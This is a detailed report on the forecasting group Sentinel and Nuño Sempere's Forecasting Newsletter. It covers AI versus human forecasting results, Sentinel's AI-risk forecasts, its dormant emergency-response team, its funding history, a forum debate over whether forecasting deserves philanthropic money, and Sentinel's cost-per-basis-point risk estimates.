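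Good Judgment also asked whether the leading systems forecast independently or mainly repeat market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices that the testers gave it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, found that no forecaster with enough settled questions on ForecastBench clearly beat those prices, not even the superforecaster median.

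Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Metaculus professionals outscored the bots in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although their lead in late 2024 could have been due to chance. The professionals were still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus's later leaderboard.

Many of Sentinel's questions concern unusual events with no prediction-market price to start from, such as a civil war after a change to the electoral system. In ForecastBench's preliminary results, 17 AI submissions ranked above superforecasters on questions without such prices. But those questions concern data series such as share prices, where looking up past values helps a great deal. It is plausible that AI can now match Sentinel's team on unusual events too, but these results aren't enough to tell.

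In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard that leaves out human forecasters altogether, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). As the institute explained in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models forecast each question and AIRO displays the median. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, the models gave higher probabilities than a panel of experts who had answered a similar question:

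| Deadline | Median of four models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models estimated a 0.01% chance within the next 12 months. At that rate, the chance would reach only about 0.04% by the end of 2030, so their forecasts imply that the danger will grow quickly. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

AIRO can repeat hundreds of forecasts without tiring human forecasters, and its median is less sensitive to a single outlier than Sentinel's geometric mean. But its list of questions is fixed, with deadlines of six months or more. Sentinel's team can write a new question the week a crisis starts and find out within two weeks whether its forecast was good, which isn't possible with a forecast for 2050.

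Sentinel's forecasters seem open to changing the current division of labour. In 2025 Sur and Sempere wrote that the team was willing to help build software that captured its skills and to spend more time deciding what the software should look for.

### From warning to action

Sentinel's founders wanted its warnings to lead to action as well as published probabilities. In Sentinel's description of its 2024 design, forecasters would alert an emergency response team before the public. The responders, or reservists, would try to get organisations with the means to act to respond. If none existed, they would do the work themselves, for example by building websites, gathering data or organising countermeasures to a cyberattack. Between crises they would practise on smaller events.

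The founders' main model was VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that telephoned American pharmacies during the Covid pandemic to find out which had vaccine doses. It is a good example of private citizens outperforming a government, but weaker support for joining responders to forecasters, because by then nobody needed an early warning of the pandemic. Some early sceptics told Sentinel to stick to forecasting. Sempere and Sur answered that a team in constant contact with the forecasters could act days sooner, and could recruit people with the right skills as a particular risk grew. They conceded that the response side was unproven.

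Sentinel's reserve team remained largely untested. Sentinel cut back its emergency work in 2025 for lack of money, and by November Sur and Sempere were writing about the team in the past tense. They called the old approach "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable" because the founders had to recruit each member themselves.

Sur and Sempere proposed an alert system that anyone could join. Volunteers would list their skills and resources when they signed up, so that Sentinel could contact the most suitable people by text, phone, Signal, WhatsApp or email. Organisations that only wanted warnings could subscribe to those. Sur and Sempere estimated that building the system and running it for a year would cost $130,000. They also wanted to hire a head of emergency response and hold drills.

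In July 2026 Sentinel's website still described the response team as "somewhat inactive". Seven of the team's nine members had been among its ten members in August 2024, and Sentinel was still considering whether to hire someone to lead it.

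## What the newsletter and Sentinel share in content, readers and money

Sempere writes for both the *Forecasting Newsletter* and Sentinel's weekly briefing. He mostly reports on forecasting as a field in the newsletter, while the briefing contains forecasts that he and his colleagues make.

| | *Forecasting Newsletter* | Sentinel's weekly briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Prediction markets, forecasting platforms and research; more personal essays in 2026 | Events that could lead to global catastrophes |
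| Frequency | Nominally monthly | Weekly |
| Authors | Sempere | Sempere, Tolga Bilge, Vidur Kapur and "belikewater" |
| Typical output | Links with commentary, opinion pieces | News summaries with the team's probabilities |
| Intended reader | People who build, fund or follow forecasting | People who want to know which dangers to worry about |
| Income | Paid subscriptions, and a grant that was not renewed | Donations and grants to Sentinel, and voluntary paid subscriptions |

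Sempere published issues of the Forecasting Newsletter in November and December 2025 and several more in the first half of 2026, while Sentinel's briefing went out every week. By June 2026 the briefing had reached 108 issues in about two years, whereas the newsletter has had 64 in more than six.

In the newsletter of 17 April 2026, Sempere suggested a way to think about 2040 without guessing when AI will match human intelligence. He would imagine how strange the world will be if technologies that are already spreading, such as driverless taxis and language models, simply continue to spread. The real 2040 should then be "at least as wacky". This sets a minimum amount of change but doesn't give a probability that can be scored. In Sentinel's briefing of 20 April, he reported the team's 14% forecast of a major cyberattack, which anyone can score after a year.

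### An argument that appears in both

The clearest overlap in content is *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay that Sempere sent to newsletter readers in early 2026. He argued that nobody should rely too much on a list of named threats, because the real one may not be on it. His example was the 2023 mutiny in which Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Russian mercenary group Wagner, marched on Moscow and then turned back. Sempere had foreseen neither the revolt nor the retreat. Preparation can also change the threat, because an attacker may choose something else if a society invests heavily in defences against biological weapons.

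He concluded that funders should pay for rapid response as well as prevention. Sur and Sempere had made nearly the same case for Sentinel a few months earlier, in their November 2025 fundraising post. They wrote that too little money went to projects that work on short time horizons and assume little about the future. The essay therefore supported the kind of organisation Sempere was running, and it mentioned Sentinel by name.

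The essay also proposed a way to release money quickly. A funder could promise $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack caused over $1 billion in damage. A funder who thinks such an attack is impossible would expect to pay nothing, and the money would be available if that belief were wrong. Sempere suggested releasing the money before the attack, once a trusted forecast put its probability at 5%, 50% or 75%.

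Even with well-calibrated forecasts, a funder who acts at a probability of 5% will prepare for something that never comes 19 times out of 20. That can still be worthwhile if early preparation is cheap. If the funder waits for 75%, most of the events will happen, but there might be little time left to prepare. A low threshold is easily crossed. Sentinel's forecast for a loss much larger than $1 billion was already 14%, although it covered cyberattacks of any kind.

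To get more forecasts of this sort, Sempere imagined putting $100 million into 100 Polymarket questions about the future of AI, with $1 million of liquidity for each. Liquidity is money available to trade with anyone who disagrees with the price. He hoped that pundits who dismiss AI progress and enthusiasts who exaggerate it would correct themselves sooner with money at stake. He thought the idea was worth doing if funding was abundant, but said that neither Polymarket nor Sentinel was the most efficient use of that much money.

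One reader objected that prices cannot measure the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect on the bet. Suppose every trader believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030. A contract that pays $1 if this does *not* happen pays out whenever its owner is alive to spend the money. Traders will therefore pay about $1 for it, minus some interest for the wait, and the opposite contract will sell for almost nothing. The price would be about the same if they believed the risk was 1% or 50%.

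This is a decisive objection to markets on extinction, and it also affects some questions about less severe outcomes. The reader's example was a market on whether the world's population will fall by 10%. Its price would reflect only disasters after which people could still collect their winnings, which excludes the cause the reader considered most likely.

The objection doesn't affect most of Sempere's project, since traders can collect on bets about a billion-dollar cyberattack or a wave of layoffs. But it means that markets are weakest on the dangers that matter most to Sentinel. Sentinel pays its forecasters for their time, so they have no financial reason to put the chance of extinction near zero, though nobody could score their forecasts after an extinction either.

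### Cross-promotion and readers

Sempere regularly uses the newsletter to promote Sentinel. In the December 2025 issue, *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting*, he told readers that Sentinel had raised $500,000 and expanded its monitoring of social media. In the April 2026 issue, he listed founders and projects he was excited about, because he believes excitement about a project makes it more likely to succeed. The list included a scenario-planning tool, a new forecasting platform and "my own Sentinel", with links to Sentinel's summaries of Reddit and Twitter.

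Sentinel also promotes the newsletter, though less prominently. Sempere's author profile, which appears alongside the briefing, calls him Sentinel's head of foresight and directs readers to the newsletter.

Sempere had come to think that good forecasts achieve little if nobody is in a position to use them. In the December issue he called this the "Cassandra problem", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and said it had led him to post more on Twitter. The budget in Sentinel's fundraising post reflected the same idea, with money for social media, design and podcasts. Sur had already worked full-time for a month to set up the podcast.

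The briefing grew from 552 subscribers in November 2024 to 3,936 a year later. The starting figure is slightly doubtful, because Sempere and Sur had claimed "over 600" in their 2024 funding memo, but the growth is about sevenfold either way. By late 2025 the briefing's audience was roughly as large as the newsletter's "few thousand".

It is unclear how many people read both the newsletter and Sentinel's briefing. Newsletter readers had plenty of chances to find the briefing, but so did others. Sentinel had 21,900 Twitter followers in November 2025, and well-known figures such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin had endorsed or shared its work. Sur and Sempere also listed readers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in the US government. They wanted to inform people who already had influential contacts, and saw no need to build their own network in Washington or San Francisco.

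### The newsletter's lost grant

In April 2026, Sempere told readers that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed, and that he now felt freer to discuss the forecasting grants of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. This suggests that Open Philanthropy had made the grant, though he did not say so in the free part of the issue. Only paying subscribers could read his comments on Open Philanthropy.

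Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. The fund had supported forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to bring forecasts into important decisions. Coefficient Giving said it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. That may help forecasters who work on AI more than it helps a newsletter about the whole field.

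By April, Sempere was also losing patience with philanthropy. He contrasted owning shares in a company with "begging people for money", and described his small investments in financial markets, friends' businesses and Paraguay, where he lives. He had come to think that shares solve a problem that prediction markets do not, because backing a company affects whether it succeeds, while a market's forecast may never reach anyone who can act on it.

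### Whether forecasting deserves the money

Soon after the fund closed, a forecaster named Marcus argued for going further in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a market that mostly uses play money, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimated that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting without clear results. By contrast, he said, campaigners had helped get hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and a malaria charity had saved about 200,000 lives. He called forecasting a solution in search of a problem and compared its supporters to people who start with a blockchain and then look for a use.

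He added that if forecasting worked, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions, but it had gone to platforms and tools instead. Sentinel is a team of forecasters, and Sempere's plan for 100 AI questions would subsidise markets of that kind. But Marcus also doubted that markets on distant events work, because traders have to tie up their money for years, and he thought asking three smart people would be more useful.

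The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which had received some of the largest grants, replied in the comments on the post. He said that the institute had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one public example, the institute's tournament predicted that AI systems would soon master most existing tests, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund better ones. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

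Confidential results may reasonably persuade a funder who has seen them, but they can't settle a public argument. The public example shows only that a forecast influenced one funder's decision about research.

A member of the Swift Centre, a group that sells forecasts to organisations, corrected Marcus's claim that the centre had received millions in funding. Most of its income came from clients, including AI laboratories, and it was advising a British minister's team. The member agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, platforms and research. He thought donors had never properly funded helping decision-makers use forecasts.

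An employee of Founders Pledge, which advises donors and had made forecasting grants itself, thought it was too early to judge. He doubted that more precision would be useful, since no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one. He thought the main benefit came from the work that goes into a forecast: choosing a useful question, breaking it into parts and bringing disagreements into the open.

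A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform, where academics predict the results of studies, replied to the remark about three smart people that asking them is itself forecasting, and that research on forecasting shows how to do it better. In her data, averaging predictions cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and five forecasters gave much of the benefit. That is encouraging for Sentinel, which has five forecasters, though predicting wars is a different task from predicting the results of experiments.

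Marcus makes a strong case against more subsidies for general forecasting platforms, and several of his critics accepted part of it. His case is weaker against paying forecasters to answer a question that someone needs answered. Sentinel falls somewhere between these two cases, because it pays forecasters but they publish mainly for a general audience. Its fundraising post lists influential readers but doesn't mention any decision that the briefing changed.

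### Sentinel's finances

Sentinel grew from a $10,000 experiment into an organisation that wanted more than $1 million.

| Date | Sentinel's funding |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | $10,000 through Manifund |
| July 2024 | $85,000 from a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| November 2024 | Seeking $345,800 to $851,500 a year |
| 2025 | $50,000 from ACX Grants, a programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten |
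| November 2025 | About $700,000 in hand, towards a budget of about $1.6 million |

The $500,000 that Sempere announced in December is probably part of the $700,000. In November 2025 Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year, so it could have continued at that level for a little over two years. But the founders wanted to expand. They proposed raising annual spending on forecasters from about $85,000 to as much as $264,000, and employing three engineers instead of the equivalent of one half-time engineer. They also wanted to set aside $100,000 that they could spend within 24 hours of an emergency.

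Subscriptions to the briefing covered only about 9% of Sentinel's spending. The briefing had 39 paying subscribers, about 1% of the total, who brought in $26,100 a year. That is about $670 each for material anyone could read for free, so these payments look more like donations than purchases. The newsletter puts some material behind a paywall, but according to Reletter it also has only tens of paying subscribers.

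In his ACX grant application, *Forecasting global disasters*, Sempere wrote that if larger donors said no, Sentinel would try to support itself through subscriptions or by selling its services to hedge funds. If that failed, it would close or shrink drastically. When a reader later suggested betting on prediction markets for income, he replied that doing it well would take too much of his time, but that he was considering it in case Sentinel failed.

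Donors also influenced what Sentinel did. Sempere wrote in the same application that Sentinel had come to focus more on forecasting and automated tools "essentially due to funder appetite" (spelling corrected). This helps explain why the emergency response team declined, even though the founders considered it central to Sentinel's purpose.

The November 2025 accounts appear to be the latest detailed ones. In July 2026 Sentinel still listed funding among its main bottlenecks, along with distribution and hiring.

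### How much risk Sentinel claims to avert

In the fundraising post, Sur and Sempere estimated that a fully funded Sentinel would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by 3.5 basis points, with a range from 0.4 to 11. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 3.5 is 0.035 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 2,900.

They then needed a standard for what counts as good value. They supposed that the world has $20 billion to spend against a 10% existential risk. Ten per cent is 1,000 basis points, so

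$20 billion ÷ 1,000 = $20 million per basis point

With a budget of $1.6 million, Sentinel would be far cheaper:

| Estimate | Basis points averted | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | $4 million |
| Central | 3.5 | $0.46 million |
| High | 11 | $0.15 million |

Sentinel would need to avert only 0.08 basis points to meet the standard, so it would still pass if the central estimate were more than 40 times too high.

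That margin is uncertain because the important inputs are judgements. The $20 billion and the 10% are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to them. If only $2 billion were available against the same risk, the standard would be $2 million per basis point, and Sentinel would not meet it on its low estimate. The basis points averted are the founders' estimate, and there is no track record of averted catastrophes to check it against. Sentinel's Brier score can't verify the estimate either, because it measures how accurate the forecasts are, not whether anyone acts on them.

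On the founders' own figure of 10% for existential risk, or 1,000 basis points, averting 3.5 basis points means that Sentinel would prevent about one in 286 of the existential catastrophes that would otherwise happen. For each one, the team would have to notice the danger in time and convince someone who could act, and that action would have to succeed where other efforts would have failed. Sur and Sempere wrote that much of Sentinel's impact depends on its forecasts being used in such a crisis. Their estimate is for the fully funded organisation they hoped to build, and in November 2025 they had raised nothing for emergency response.

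In their 2024 memo, the founders called a similar estimate a lower bound because it left out what others could learn from the experiment. In 2025 they repeated that point but added that the estimate might be too optimistic because they had made it themselves. They published the model and invited readers to enter their own probabilities.
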